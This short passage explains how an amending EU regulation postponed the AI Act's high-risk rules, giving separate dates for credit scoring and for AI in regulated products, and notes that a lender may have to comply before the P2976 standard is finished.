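The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act so that the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If the P2976 group doesn't finish until its authorisation expires, very probably at the end of 2027, the lender will have to comply with the Act before it can read the standard.
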